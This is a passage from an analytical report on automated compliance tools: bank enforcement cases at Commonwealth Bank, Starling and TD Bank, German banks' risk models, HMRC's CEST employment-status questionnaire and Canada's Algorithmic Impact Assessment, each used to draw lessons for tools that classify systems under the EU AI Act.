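Axios' *The privacy smokescreen* (2019) quotes a privacy lawyer who calls it "a false conclusion" to say assessments aren't working. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, whose research Waldman discusses, interviewed chief privacy officers regarded as leaders in their field. Several treated the law as a minimum and felt responsible for keeping customers' trust. The officers they interviewed were probably better than average, just as people who complain to a researcher at a conference may be unhappier than average.

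A required form can also give a compliance officer some authority with executives. One chief privacy officer told Waldman that clearer rules would make it possible to go to the executives and say, "look, we have to do this". A "high-risk" result from a checker could help in the same way, particularly in a small firm where nobody had previously asked whether the system was high-risk. It could do so even if the checker's list of duties were incomplete.

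This benefit is plausible, but the crawls can't measure it and Waldman didn't try to. To measure it, researchers would need to compare what similar firms with and without the tool did afterwards.

### From cookie banners to AI tiers

Cookie violation rates are weak evidence of how many AI systems are in the wrong tier. A user's refusal of cookies may have to reach hundreds of companies, many of which lose money if they respect it. There are fewer points where an AI system's tier can fail to be passed on, because it mainly has to reach people inside one firm and its customers.

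A consent platform records the visitor's click directly, so its most important input is nearly always right, whereas an AI Act checker has only somebody's description of a product. Even so, an accurate record of a refusal often fails to change what a website does. An accurate "high-risk" label is therefore weak evidence that anybody has tested the system for bias or trained the people who are supposed to oversee it.

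Wrong tiers will also be much harder to find than cookie violations. Crawlers are best at detecting technical facts, such as a missing button or a cookie that appears too early. Dimova and colleagues deliberately left out questions that need legal judgement, such as whether a site may refuse entry to people who reject cookies. Most AI Act classification depends on such questions, so under-classification could continue for years without anyone being able to measure how common it is.

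Researchers may be able to get round this partly by comparing public entries in the register of systems exempted under Article 6(3), once it begins to fill, with the providers' advertising, much of which is online. For example, a provider might register a system as a tool for preparing documents while telling recruiters on its website that it produces a ranked shortlist. Such a mismatch would give an authority good reason to ask for the file, though it wouldn't settle whether the derogation applied.

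## Automated compliance in finance and security: enforcement records and bank data

Banks also use rule engines for compliance. When one fails badly, a regulator may publish enough detail to show which rule was wrong, how long the fault lasted and who found it, but there is no such record yet for AI Act tools.

Most of the banks' software does one of two jobs. *Sanctions screening* compares the names of customers, and of people who send or receive payments, with official lists of people whose assets a government has frozen. *Transaction monitoring* applies rules called scenarios to transactions. One scenario might flag a personal account that receives at least two transfers totalling $10,000 or more within five business days. A match in either system produces an alert, which an employee investigates. The bank then reports to the authorities any activity that still looks suspicious.

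Australian banks have to report every cash transaction of A$10,000 or more within ten business days, whether or not it seems suspicious. Few legal rules are easier to write as code, but Commonwealth Bank of Australia still missed tens of thousands of these reports.

### Commonwealth Bank: a code missing from a list

In May 2012 the bank introduced machines that counted a customer's cash and credited it to an account immediately. Its reporting software recognised these deposits by two transaction codes, so the rule looked roughly like this:

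```
if code in [5022, 4013] and cash >= 10000:
    create report
```

Commonwealth Bank tested its reporting software at launch, and it worked. According to a statement the bank agreed with AUSTRAC, Australia's financial intelligence agency, and included in *CBA and AUSTRAC resolve AML/CTF proceedings subject to Federal Court approval* (2018), customers had been seeing an error message in online banking after some cash deposits. In November 2012 the bank removed the message by giving those deposits a new code, 5000, but nobody added the code to the list in the reporting software.

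Over nearly three years, the software missed 53,506 deposits worth A$624.7 million. They made up about 95% of the reportable deposits at the machines, so a separate check of the machines would have revealed a serious problem. But they came to only 2.3% of the bank's threshold reports for the period, which would have been easy to overlook in the total. According to the agreed statement, the cause was a lack of risk management, assurance and oversight.

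AUSTRAC noticed the gap in August 2015, when it couldn't find threshold reports for two large deposits that the bank had mentioned in a report about suspicious activity. Once AUSTRAC asked, the bank found the fault and filed all the missing reports within about six weeks. By then, 1,656 of the deposits in those reports had turned out to involve transactions or accounts connected with money laundering investigations. Late reports are much less useful to the police because they can no longer trace the money.

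A second fault began in October 2012, when the bank merged data from two systems. After the merger, 778,370 accounts had a blank in the field that showed whether they were personal or commercial. The monitoring rules for accounts depended on that field, so they did not work as intended. The bank discovered the fault itself in June 2014 but took until October 2015 to fill in every blank. Nobody knows how many transactions went unmonitored. A blank answer about profiling can likewise stop the rules in an AI Act checker from working as intended.

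People made serious mistakes too. The team that reviewed alerts believed it didn't have to report suspicious activity if it had reported something similar on the same account in the previous three months. As a result, it failed to file 40 reports on time and never filed 22 of them. Staff also misunderstood what to do with information from the police. The bank had launched the machines without the risk assessment its own procedures required, although it had templates for such assessments and employees whose job was to do them.

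When Commonwealth Bank did assess its deposit machines in July 2016, it rated the remaining risk as low because monitoring software covered them and staff were reporting suspicious deposits. AUSTRAC had warned banks seven months earlier that machines without daily deposit limits were a significant vulnerability. The bank later accepted that monitoring alone had not been enough, and introduced limits between November 2017 and April 2018. The assessment gave false assurance because the bank treated the existence of the software as evidence that the risk was under control.

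The bank agreed to pay a penalty of A$700 million. Banking Day's *CBA pays $700m to shut down money laundering case* attributes A$125 million to the late reports and A$100 million to the unmonitored accounts. About two-thirds of the penalty was therefore for other failures, many of them human.

### Starling: 39 names out of 3,088

Starling is a British bank that customers use through an app. It grew from about 43,000 customers in 2017 to 3.6 million in 2023. According to the Financial Conduct Authority's enforcement decision, *Final Notice* (2024), Starling's screening software had the wrong settings from July 2017 to January 2023. Of the 3,088 people on the UK sanctions list, it compared individual customers only with the 39 (about 1.3%) who were British citizens or residents.

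Starling's system produced no sanctions alerts about individual customers between July 2022 and the end of January 2023, although the software was still running. A bank with mostly ordinary British customers would expect few real matches, but a working system also produces false ones, for instance when a customer shares a name with someone on the list. Nobody reacted to the lack of alerts because the bank didn't compile figures on them. It also had no formal method for testing the system's settings and no record that anyone had tested them. Entering a fictitious customer with the name of a sanctioned person living abroad would probably have exposed the fault in minutes.

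After correcting the settings, Starling screened its 3.5 million active customers again and got about 48,000 alerts. Most were presumably false matches, but the bank found at least one sanctioned person who had opened an account.

The FCA noticed part of the problem almost two years before the bank fixed it. In March 2021 it wrote to Starling that the bank was screening customers only against people known to live in the UK or have links to it, although the bank's policy promised to use UK, EU, UN and American lists. Starling accepted the risk that a sanctioned person might move to the UK without the authorities knowing and then open an account. In its decision, the FCA calls the fault a misconfiguration, but some people at the bank evidently knew that the screening was narrow and considered this a reasonable choice. The bank's compliance department found the actual setting in January 2023,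 when it reviewed the whole process.

The penalty, just under £29 million after a discount for settling, also covered a separate failure. In September 2021 Starling had agreed not to open accounts for high-risk customers until its controls improved, but it then opened 54,359 such accounts. The programmers in the bankruptcy experiment knew there was a law to encode, but a consultancy that investigated Starling found that nobody had told the engineers who had to build the restriction into the bank's systems that it existed.

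Part of the remedy was more automation, so the case gives little support for returning to manual checks. The number of prohibited accounts fell sharply after Starling introduced automated daily checks in the first half of 2023, and in April 2024 the bank reported its first month without a breach.

### TD Bank: gaps that the staff knew about

Better testing would probably have revealed the faults at Commonwealth Bank and Starling, but employees at the American arm of Canada's TD Bank had known about the largest gaps there for years.

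TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 to charges that included conspiracy to launder money. The IRS announcement, *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024), states that 92% of the bank's transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, went unmonitored between January 2018 and April 2024. The unmonitored transactions included most cheques and all domestic payments through ACH, the network American banks use for wages and regular bills.

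The *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime agency, has much more detail. The bank admits the facts in its plea agreements but neither admits nor denies the order's other findings.

According to FinCEN, TD began in 2008 with its software vendor's standard monitoring scenarios and didn't consider whether they suited its products. In 2012 employees proposed a scenario for domestic ACH payments, but a senior manager rejected it. An internal review in 2017 correctly reported that the bank wasn't actively monitoring these payments. Later reviews reported that the system covered ACH, but it covered only the small share of ACH payments that were international. Nobody had tested which transactions the software was picking up, and an executive who read the later reviews would have had no reason to worry.

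Other gaps came from decisions meant to be temporary. In 2011, managers paused a monitoring scenario for large cash deposits into business accounts, and it stayed off for at least a decade. FinCEN calculates that it would have produced more than 150 alerts about one group of customers who claimed to trade in precious metals.

Some scenarios were running but had unsuitable thresholds. TD launched Zelle, a service for small payments between individuals, in 2017. It later added Zelle to scenarios designed for bank wires, such as one that required at least $10,000 within five business days, but Zelle had a limit of $2,500 a day and $10,000 in 30 days. The bank expected these scenarios to produce fewer than ten alerts a month, yet it cited them to a regulator as examples of how it monitored Zelle, without mentioning the thresholds.

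#### Fewer alerts as a goal

Each alert takes an investigator's time, and TD was short of investigators. In 2018 it had a backlog of more than 70,000 alerts. Managers worked under what they called a "flat cost paradigm". The officer responsible for anti-money-laundering compliance and that officer's counterpart at group level both listed keeping to it among their accomplishments.

When the bank reviewed its list of high-risk countries, managers approved only changes that wouldn't increase the number of false alarms. Staff could therefore remove a country that had become safer but couldn't add one that had become more dangerous. Adding all the missing countries would have increased monthly alerts from the cash machine scenarios by more than 250%.

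In the terms used for AI Act classifiers, TD was improving precision and neglecting recall. This is tempting because investigators look at every alert, so a manager soon knows how many are false, but nobody has a record of the transactions that the software misses. A company with an AI Act checker will face a similar temptation, because product teams will complain when a system is wrongly labelled "high-risk" and everyone involved will be happy when one is wrongly labelled "not high-risk".

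#### How the gap came out

TD saw the size of the gap when it compared its old software with the planned replacement. A manager's reaction in August 2023 was "WOW", and executives saw at least four presentations about the gap over the following months. According to FinCEN, they neither told regulators nor put temporary controls in place, and the bank began to act only after one of its regulators learned of the gaps.

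Running two systems on the same transactions was a good test and produced the right answer, but the people who received that answer didn't act on it.

Manual controls at TD also failed. Staff produced a monthly report on the customers who handled the most cash. In 2020, one of the top customers was a supposed clothing company that moved between $8 million and $20 million a quarter, partly during the pandemic. An analyst pointed this out, but the responsible officer's only comment was to ask for the report less often. The man behind the company's transactions had given bank employees more than $57,000 in gift cards. When branch staff reported suspicions about his network, an investigations manager told them they could stop sending reports for six months because an investigation was already under way.

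People also caught things the software missed. In 2021 an employee's referral, made outside the automated system, led an analyst to accounts with strong signs of human trafficking. Many of them used Zelle or similar services, and no scenario had flagged them.

Latham & Watkins' *Landmark Bank Secrecy Act Resolution Signals Increasing Focus* (2024) lists penalties against one bank of $1.89 billion from the Justice Department, $1.3 billion from FinCEN, $450 million from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (which supervises national banks), and $123.5 million from the Federal Reserve. These amounts overlap because the Justice Department credited the bank for its payment to the Federal Reserve.

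| Bank | Main fault | How long it lasted | Who brought it to light | Penalty for the whole case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth Bank | Reporting rule lacked a new transaction code | November 2012 to September 2015 | AUSTRAC, from two missing reports | A$700 million |
| Starling | Screening covered 39 of 3,088 listed people | July 2017 to January 2023 | The bank's compliance department, after an earlier FCA warning about narrow screening | £29 million |
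| TD Bank | No monitoring of most transactions | At least 2012 to 2024 | Employees knew of parts of it; the bank acted after a regulator found out | Four overlapping penalties, the largest $1.89 billion |

### Bamberger's warning about compliance software

Kenneth Bamberger described several of these problems in a law review article, *Technologies of Compliance* (2010). Companies were buying a great deal of software to manage risk and comply with the law. Bamberger thought it could be very useful but saw four dangers. Engineers end up interpreting legal requirements. The software presents uncertain risks as if they were well understood. Managers defer to its results, especially when that suits them. Outsiders, including regulators, find it hard to see how the software reaches those results. He argued that all of this had contributed to the financial crisis.

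The bank cases support some of these points better than others. TD's regulator learned the names of the Zelle scenarios but not the thresholds that made them nearly useless, which is the kind of opacity Bamberger had in mind. Commonwealth Bank's 2016 assessment looks like deference to software. Engineers' interpretations of the law played a smaller part. Starling's engineers had never heard of the restriction on high-risk customers, and the missing code at Commonwealth Bank was a by-product of fixing an error message.

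Automation bias explains the TD case less well than the others. Many TD employees distrusted the monitoring system and wrote to their managers about it. More training in questioning software would have made little difference, because the employees who already questioned the system had no power to change it.

### When the regulator writes the code

The FCA and the Bank of England also tried rules as code in finance, through the Digital Regulatory Reporting pilots they ran with several large banks in 2018 and 2019. The idea was for a bank to connect the official code to its own records and have the code produce the report.

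The prototypes showed that this was technically possible for a few reporting requirements. The harder part was connecting the code to the banks' records. Each bank stores its data differently, so each has to work out which of its fields correspond to the terms in the rule. That work is expensive, and a bank has to repeat some of it whenever its systems change. The regulators moved to a longer programme to reform data collection, with common data standards as a major part, rather than replacing the reporting rulebook with executable code.

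Official code for the threshold rule would still have depended on Commonwealth Bank's own records. The code would have referred to "cash transactions of A$10,000 or more", but the bank would have had to list the codes it used for cash, and that list contained the mistake. An official rule engine for the AI Act would have the same limitation, because a company would still have to decide whether its own product profiles people.

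### Allegations about security certification

Companies also use compliance software to prepare for security audits. The software gathers evidence, such as whether employees' laptops are encrypted. An independent auditor then examines the evidence and writes a report the company can show to customers. This process works only if the auditor's conclusion depends on the evidence.

In 2026 anonymous critics alleged that customers of Delve, a company that sells automated compliance software, had received nearly identical reports with audit conclusions written in advance. Delve denied this. Anonymous allegations are much weaker evidence than the facts that Commonwealth Bank agreed with AUSTRAC, and these can't support any conclusion about how security certification generally works.

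A conclusion written before anyone had examined the evidence would be far more serious than similar wording across reports. Similar wording is not necessarily a sign of impropriety, because auditors use templates and small software companies often have similar controls. A buyer who reads only one report couldn't detect either problem, since the similarity appears only when someone compares several reports.

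### How German banks estimated their own risk

Enforcement files are a poor guide to how often compliance software fails, because a bank whose software works properly never becomes the subject of a notice, and regulators reserve the largest penalties for the worst cases. The files also don't show how the same bank would have done without the software, which is the comparison that matters most to a buyer. During the period of the fault, Commonwealth Bank filed about 2.3 million threshold reports and processed more than 16 million transactions a day, more than any team could have checked by hand.

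To learn how common an error is, researchers need data on ordinary cases as well as scandals. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) uses such data on loans from German banks to study *capital requirements*, the rules on how much shareholders' money a bank must use to fund its lending so that it can absorb losses.

Before 2007, the rules put loans into broad categories, each with a fixed capital requirement. The Basel II reform then let banks use their own statistical models to estimate the probability that a borrower would default within a year, once supervisors had approved each model. The lower the estimate, the less capital the bank needed for the loan. This resembles self-classification under the AI Act, except that an AI provider doesn't need anyone's approval.

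Banks moved to the new system one group of loans at a time, which gave Behn and colleagues a very good comparison. Suppose a manufacturer borrows from two large banks. At the first, the loan is already under the new system, so the estimate of the manufacturer's default risk affects the bank's capital requirement. At the second, the loan is still waiting for the supervisor's approval, so the estimate does not affect the requirement. Both banks are estimating the same company's default risk in the same year, so their estimates should be about equal on average.

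Banks' estimates of default rates were 22% to 29% lower where they affected the capital requirement than where they did not. For a typical loan, this reduced the requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%. The estimates were also lower than the default rates that later occurred. If the banks had used the actual rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion, or 76%, more capital for the loans under the new system.

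#### Error or strategy

Behn and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that the banks made honest mistakes, although the financial crisis that began soon after the reform makes such mistakes more plausible. The banks charged higher interest on the loans under the new system, so they seem to have known the loans were risky. The banks that were shortest of capital, and so had the most to gain, tended to report lower probabilities of default even for the same borrower. The mismatch between capital requirements and losses was also worse under the version of the rules that let banks estimate more of the inputs themselves.

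When an existing loan moved to the new system, its estimate did not change significantly, so the banks don't appear to have gone back and lowered their figures, as some of the auditors did with their sample sizes. But by 2010, estimates for loans made in the first year after the reform were too low by about one percentage point more than estimates for loans made the year before. Behn and colleagues suggest that the models became less accurate because the reform had changed the banks' incentives. They compare this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being reliable once people have a reason to influence it.

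This is stronger evidence than anything available on AI Act tools, because the design holds the borrower and the year constant, and the banks' estimates can be checked independently against actual defaults. But it covers only one country, and the data end in 2012. The researchers accept that other explanations are possible and don't assess whether the reform did more harm than good overall. The 22% to 29% figure also can't be applied to AI classification, because a bank can understate a default probability slightly, whereas a provider either claims an exemption or doesn't, and could be penalised for a false claim.

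Official approval didn't remove the effect, and that finding probably does carry over to AI classification. Supervisors had examined these models and often waited for more data before approving them. A low estimate for any single borrower would have looked reasonable, and the pattern became visible only when researchers compared many loans across banks. An authority that checks AI Act files one at a time could miss a similar pattern. In a later review, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) argue for simpler rules that leave banks less discretion, such as limits on a bank's total borrowing relative to its capital.

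#### What inspectors found in newer models

In *Severity over quantity*, a European Central Bank working paper, Beyer and Kund caution that many studies of banks' models used data from before the current Basel III rules. They also cite supervisory data suggesting that a sizeable share of models don't underestimate risk. Some banks voluntarily add a safety margin to their estimates.

The bank data come from 267 inspections between 2014 and 2020 in which supervisors required a bank to hold extra capital until it had corrected a model. The extra capital totaled tens of billions of euros. The sample includes only inspections that ended this way, so it can't be used to estimate what share of models are faulty, but it can be used to compare models that needed small corrections with those that needed large ones.

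The number of deficiencies inspectors found had no significant effect on the size of the correction. Almost all of the difference in size came from how severe the deficiencies were, and the severe ones mostly involved breaches of the rules on how banks handle the data that go into their models.

Beyer and Kund conclude that supervisors should concentrate on these data problems. The same advice would suit a company that buys compliance software with a dashboard that counts passed checks. In 2013, a monitoring system at Commonwealth Bank could have passed nearly every item on a long checklist while the account type was blank for 778,370 accounts.

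## Official questionnaires that assign a legal status

Some governments publish questionnaires that assign a legal status based on a person's answers, much as an AI Act checker does. The best documented is a British tax form that people have used millions of times since 2017. Mistakes about the status it covers have cost public bodies hundreds of millions of pounds, so auditors and a parliamentary committee have closely examined how it works in practice.

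### The employment test behind the British form

Check Employment Status for Tax (CEST) is an online tool from HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority. The user answers multiple-choice questions about a job, and the tool classifies the worker as employed or self-employed for tax purposes.

The result matters most for contractors who work through their own companies, because they usually pay less tax than employees doing the same job. The IR35 rules, introduced in 2000, remove that advantage from contractors who in practice work as employees. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the implementation of IR35 tax reforms* (2022), HMRC estimated in 2016 that only 10% of these companies were applying the rules correctly. The government therefore made the organisation that hires the contractor decide whether the rules apply, first for public bodies in April 2017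 and then for medium and large private organisations in April 2021. A hirer who wrongly decides that a contractor is outside the rules can be liable for the tax.

No single statute defines employment. Courts use a three-part test from a 1968 case, which HSF Kramer, a law firm, discusses in its account of a recent dispute about football referees:

1. The hirer has to pay for the work and the worker has to do it personally. Lawyers call this *mutuality of obligation*.
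2. The hirer has enough control over the worker.
3. Everything else about the arrangement, taken together, is consistent with employment.

The last part is hard to write as code because it has no fixed list of conditions. Tax Adviser's *PGMOL v HMRC* (2026) points out that tribunals can legitimately reach different conclusions on similar facts. CEST has to replace a tribunal's judgement with fixed rules on a few topics, such as whether the worker may send a substitute, who controls the work, and how much financial risk the worker takes.

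### The dispute over mutuality of obligation

Until 2025, CEST had no question about mutuality of obligation. A notice told users that mutuality was a precondition for using the tool. Critics said HMRC had left out a third of the legal test. HMRC replied that mutuality means only that one side must pay and the other must work, which is true of any contract to do a job.

The referees' case tested this view. HMRC argued that referees working for Professional Game Match Officials Ltd were employees. In *Commissioners for His Majesty’s Revenue and Customs v Professional Game Match Officials* (2024), the UK Supreme Court decided that each match involved enough mutuality and control to satisfy the first two parts of the test. It sent the case back to a tribunal to consider the third. In May 2026 the tribunal found that the referees were not employees, and HMRC decided not to appeal.

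*HMRC concedes defeat on referees as decade-long IR35 fight ends* (Young, 2026) reports that both sides felt vindicated. HMRC had been right that the first part of the test requires very little. But the referees' obligations ended after every match and neither side had promised the other further work, and the tribunal gave this weight when it looked at the whole relationship. The tribunal therefore considered mutuality twice, while CEST had dealt only with the first, easier part of the test.

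HMRC's employment status tool, as revised in April 2025, includes the question "Do you have, or will there be, a contract in place?" According to *ESM11036*, a page of HMRC's staff manual, a user who answers "no" cannot continue, and answering "yes" has no effect on the result. Bird & Bird's *Spot the Difference* instead describes the new question as being about whether the parties have to offer and accept further work, and welcomes the change for that reason. If tax lawyers can read the question that way, many hirers probably will too.

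Dave Chaplin, who attended the referees' hearings, told Young that CEST gives an "indeterminate" result for the facts of the case, which the judge said was not finely balanced. Chaplin runs a company that sells IR35 compliance services and chose which answers to enter, so this is weaker evidence than an independent test would be. If Chaplin is right, the tool's fault is fairly mild, because a hirer who gets an "indeterminate" result at least knows to get advice.

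### One result in five is undetermined

HMRC designed CEST to leave close cases undecided. HMRC's *Check Employment Status for Tax (CEST) usage data* explains that the tool gives a status only when the facts provided make it certain, and that settling more cases would require complex questions that most users don't need. The National Audit Office reports that CEST gave no status in 15% of cases between March 2017 and October 2019, and in 20% after HMRC changed the questions. The increase isn't necessarily bad, since the older version may have given a status too readily.

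HMRC stopped publishing usage figures in September 2021. Computer Weekly's *IR35* includes later figures, which Chaplin spent 16 months obtaining through a freedom of information request. These later figures cover contractors who work through a company or other intermediary.

| Financial year | Uses | Outside IR35 | Inside IR35 | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | 458,413 | 50% | 31% | 19% |
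| 2021–22 | 512,025 | 55% | 25% | 20% |
| 2023–24 | 138,758 | 64% | 17% | 19% |

The "outside" share rose by 14 points, although London Loves Business reports that the tool's logic had not changed. Hirers may have stopped checking jobs that were obviously inside the rules, so that genuine contractors would make up a larger share of the remaining checks. They may also have learned which answers lead to "outside", like the auditors who adjusted their inputs to get a smaller sample. Neither explanation can be tested with these figures because HMRC doesn't record who uses the tool or keep individual results.

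A hirer who gets an undetermined result from HMRC's CEST tool still has to decide how to tax the contractor. HMRC refers such users to its detailed guidance. Between November 2019 and August 2021, people opened the CEST guidance from the tool's landing page about 216,000 times. The tool gave about 377,000 undetermined results in the same period, so many of the people who needed the guidance can't have reached it that way. Some will have found it elsewhere or paid an adviser.

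HMRC published the tool's logic in April 2025. Bird & Bird counted 72 routes through it, of which 34 end in "unable to determine", 33 in employment and five in self-employment. These counts don't establish that the tool favours HMRC, because some routes may be used far more often than others. In 2023–24, under largely the same logic, 64% of the results for contractors with an intermediary were "outside". A few common combinations of answers must have produced most of those results, so a mistake in one of those answers could affect many contractors.

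### The tax bills

The National Audit Office found that departments and agencies had paid or expected to pay £263 million in their 2020–21 accounts for applying the rules wrongly. The Department for Work and Pensions had the largest bill, at £87.9 million, followed by the Ministry of Justice group at £72 million and the Home Office at £29.5 million. These sums overstate the tax the state had lost, because HMRC did not deduct what contractors and their companies had already paid, and the contractors could claim that tax back.

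More bills have followed. *Cabinet Office sets aside £38.5m for IR35 bill after HMRC ruling* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the department stated in its accounts for five years that it had applied the rules with care. In the 2021–22 accounts, it added that HMRC's audit had "found no fault" so far. In October 2025, HMRC concluded that the department's processes had been inadequate and that it had not taken reasonable care. The earlier accounts gave readers false assurance, although they also included a warning that a large bill was possible.

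The Foreign Office now treats 438 of 500 contractor roles as inside the IR35 rules (Ingham, *Foreign Office puts 438 of 500 contractor roles inside IR35 after review*, 2026). The Home Office's latest provision for IR35 failings is £80.7m (The Global Recruiter, *Home Office Sets Aside £80.7m For IR35 failings*, 2026). *NHS England Face IR35 Liability “in the Tens of Millions* (The Global Recruiter, 2026) reports that up to 4,500 people there are affected.

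Using CEST is optional, so these later bills are evidence against the tool only if the departments relied on it. The earlier bills are more clearly linked to the tool, because HMRC told the National Audit Office that the public bodies had failed to take reasonable care, including when they answered CEST's questions.

### Errors in the tool and errors in the answers

The most common mistake HMRC found was about substitutes. The original CEST had a question about whether the hirer would "ever reject" a substitute with the same skills and security clearance. Suppose a department hires an IT specialist under a contract that lets it refuse any replacement. The hiring manager answers that the department would always accept one, because they have never refused a replacement and can't imagine doing so. If the manager also answers that the specialist would have to pay the substitute, CEST returns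 "self-employed".

The manager has described the department's practice honestly, but the legal test is whether the department has the right to refuse a substitute. HMRC counts this as an error in the answer, and strictly it is one, because the rules would have given the right result from the correct answer. But the wording of the question encouraged the error. HMRC's *Digital User Research Reports* quote a contractor who noticed the same difficulty in HMRC's own usability tests: "Yes I 'could' send a substitute, but it's whether they 'would' be accepted". HMRC changed some of the confusing questions in November 2019, more than two years after public bodies started relying on them.

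The Public Accounts Committee's *Lessons from implementing IR35 reforms* (2022) called the departments' failures unacceptable, but also criticised HMRC for rushing the reforms and for issuing long, general guidance that was not built into its CEST tool. HMRC had released the full version of the tool only a month before public bodies had to start making decisions.

In HMRC's 2018 research, 91% of public bodies that ran their own payroll nevertheless called CEST helpful. Some of them may have been getting wrong results without realising it, since a user who misreads a question can still get a clear result.

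#### Tests against court decisions

HMRC has tested CEST on real tax cases, which appear to provide the independent set of correct answers that AI Act tools lack. HMRC's *Enhancement to the Check Employment Status for Tax (CEST) Technical Testing* reports results for five cases that HMRC had lost. Staff entered the facts twice, once as the judge had found them and once as HMRC had seen them.

| Source of the facts | Tribunal's decision | CEST's result |
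|---|---|---|
| The judge's findings | Outside IR35 in all five | Outside IR35 in all five |
| HMRC's view of the facts | Outside IR35 in all five | Inside IR35 in all five |

The same rules gave opposite results for the same contractors, depending on who described the work. The disputes in these cases were almost entirely about those descriptions. This reflects well on the tool, but it also means that a tool of this kind can't settle such disputes.

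The five-out-of-five match with the judges is weaker evidence than it seems, because HMRC's staff had to turn each judgment into multiple-choice answers. Where the judge had made no finding on a question, they chose the best approximation from what the two sides had argued, and they knew which result the tribunal had reached. ContractorCalculator, the contractors' website that Chaplin also runs, claims in *£200m tax reclaim among multiple consequences of HMRC’s malfunctioning CEST tool* that the original version was wrong in 42% of 24 test cases. It also had to translate judgments into answers, and it had the opposite interest in the result. Testing a classification tool therefore requires someone independent to fill in the form, as well as an independent decision to compare the result with.

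HMRC's compliance teams tested the tool on another 86 settled or active cases, and the result was undetermined in 12. In two of the others, the result was "self-employed" when the testers used the taxpayer's interpretation of one section of the form, and "employed" when they used HMRC's. That section was about financial risk in one case and control in the other.

The testing also showed that some questions, mainly on control, let users manipulate their answers to get the result they wanted. HMRC says it dealt with this by adding a warning that users must accept before they start and by publishing guidance on how to answer. The flight simulator experiments give little reason to expect a warning to help much. The 2025 version also lets users review and change their answers at the end of each section. This helps people correct mistakes, but HMRC keeps no log that would distinguish a correction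 from an answer changed to suit the hirer.

### What HMRC's promise covers

HMRC's *ESM11010* states that HMRC will stand by a CEST result if the information is accurate and the user has followed its guidance. The promise doesn't cover arrangements contrived to get a particular result, and it ends if the contract or the way of working changes materially. A hirer who reaches a decision some other way gets no such protection, because HMRC does not approve status decisions in advance, according to its *Next steps*.

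The promise is valuable if the tool's rules are wrong. A hirer who answers correctly and gets "outside" because HMRC has weighed the answers badly should not have to pay for HMRC's mistake. Few software vendors would accept the risk of covering such mistakes in their own tools.

HMRC's promise to stand by the tool's result offers much less protection against the errors that led to the bills, because *ESM11025* withdraws the promise if a check finds the answers inaccurate. HMRC does the checking and also writes the guidance on how to interpret the questions. In the five tribunal cases, someone who had entered the facts as the judge later found them would have got "outside" and still faced a dispute, because HMRC believed those facts were wrong. The promise would have protected that person only after they won in court. Computer Weekly's *HMRC slammed for 'needlessly' pursuing CEST-assured outside-IR35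 contractor* reports a similar alleged case, in which HMRC spent three years investigating an engineer whose contracts the tool had placed outside the rules.

Hirers also need to keep their own evidence. HMRC does not store the tool's results, and it once deleted the source code from a public website by mistake. It restored the code, but Computer Weekly reports that the record of past updates was lost.

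The contractor has less protection than the hirer. A hirer worried about a tax bill may decide that a contractor is inside the rules to be safe. The contractor can object and must get a reply within 45 days, but the Public Accounts Committee found no independent route of appeal if the hirer refuses to change its decision. The National Audit Office had heard complaints that hirers were doing this but found no clear evidence of how common it was.

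### Canada's points system

Canada's federal government has a questionnaire for automated decision systems, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), which is closer in subject to an AI Act checker. A government directive requires departments to complete it when they start designing a system and again before they put it into use. The result is an impact level from I (little or no impact) to IV (very high impact). Higher levels bring stricter requirements, for example on expert review and human involvement in decisions.

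Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) adds up points, unlike a rule engine for the AI Act. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, last updated in May 2026, lists the maximum points for each area.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
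| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** |

Another 41 questions cover consultations and safeguards and produce a mitigation score of up to 77. If that score is at least 80% of its maximum, the tool reduces the raw impact score by 15%. Otherwise it leaves the raw score unchanged. The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines the level: up to 25% is Level I, 26–50% is Level II, 51–75% is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV.

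Suppose a department wants software that recommends which benefit claims to investigate, and the department's answers add up to 90 raw points. To get the deduction, it needs at least 62 mitigation points, because the threshold is 80 per cent of 77, or 61.6.

| | 61 mitigation points | 62 mitigation points |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the mitigation maximum | 79.2% | 80.5% |
| Final score | 90 | 90 × 0.85 = 76.5 |
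| Share of 169 | 53.3% | 45.3% |
| Impact level | III | II |

For raw scores of 44 to 49, 87 to 99, and 129 to 149, the deduction lowers the level and reduces the safeguards that the directive requires. One more point, perhaps from an answer about whom the department consulted, can trigger it. An argument for the deduction is that it gives departments a reason to plan safeguards early. But the department reports its own safeguards, and under the AI Act a provider can't leave the high-risk tier by promising good oversight.

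#### Unknown answers and severe harms

The instructions tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option if they don't know an answer. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, because an unknown safeguard earns no credit, but for questions about risk it means a department can get a lower level by knowing less about its own system. If the team in the example didn't know the answers to risk questions worth six points, its raw score would be 84, or 49.7%, and the system would be Level II without any deduction. CEST handles missing answers better, because it gives no result if the user leaves out required information.

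Adding up points also means that no single harm can decide the level. A system that scored the maximum for both Decision and Impact, and zero elsewhere, would have 60 points, or 35.5%, which is Level II. No real system would score zero in every other area, but the level still depends heavily on matters such as data sources and project details. Under the AI Act, by contrast, a single Annex III use normally makes a system high-risk.

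A smaller problem is that a raw score of 43, which is 25.4% of the maximum, falls between the published ranges for Levels I and II. The software presumably rounds it up or down, but the guidance doesn't specify which.

#### The published assessments

Departments must publish their results, so outsiders can read the answers as well as the level. IRCC (2023), Canada's immigration department, reported 52 raw points and 35 mitigation points for one of its systems, which put it at Level II. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that manages the workload of benefit claims show 30 raw points, 29 mitigation points and Level I. At that level, the department did not have to get a peer review or give notice of the system.

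Neither system got the deduction, since each one's final score equals its raw score. Two assessments are too few to show how often other departments get it. Comparing scores over time is difficult because the government keeps revising the form. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) covers all 13 sections.

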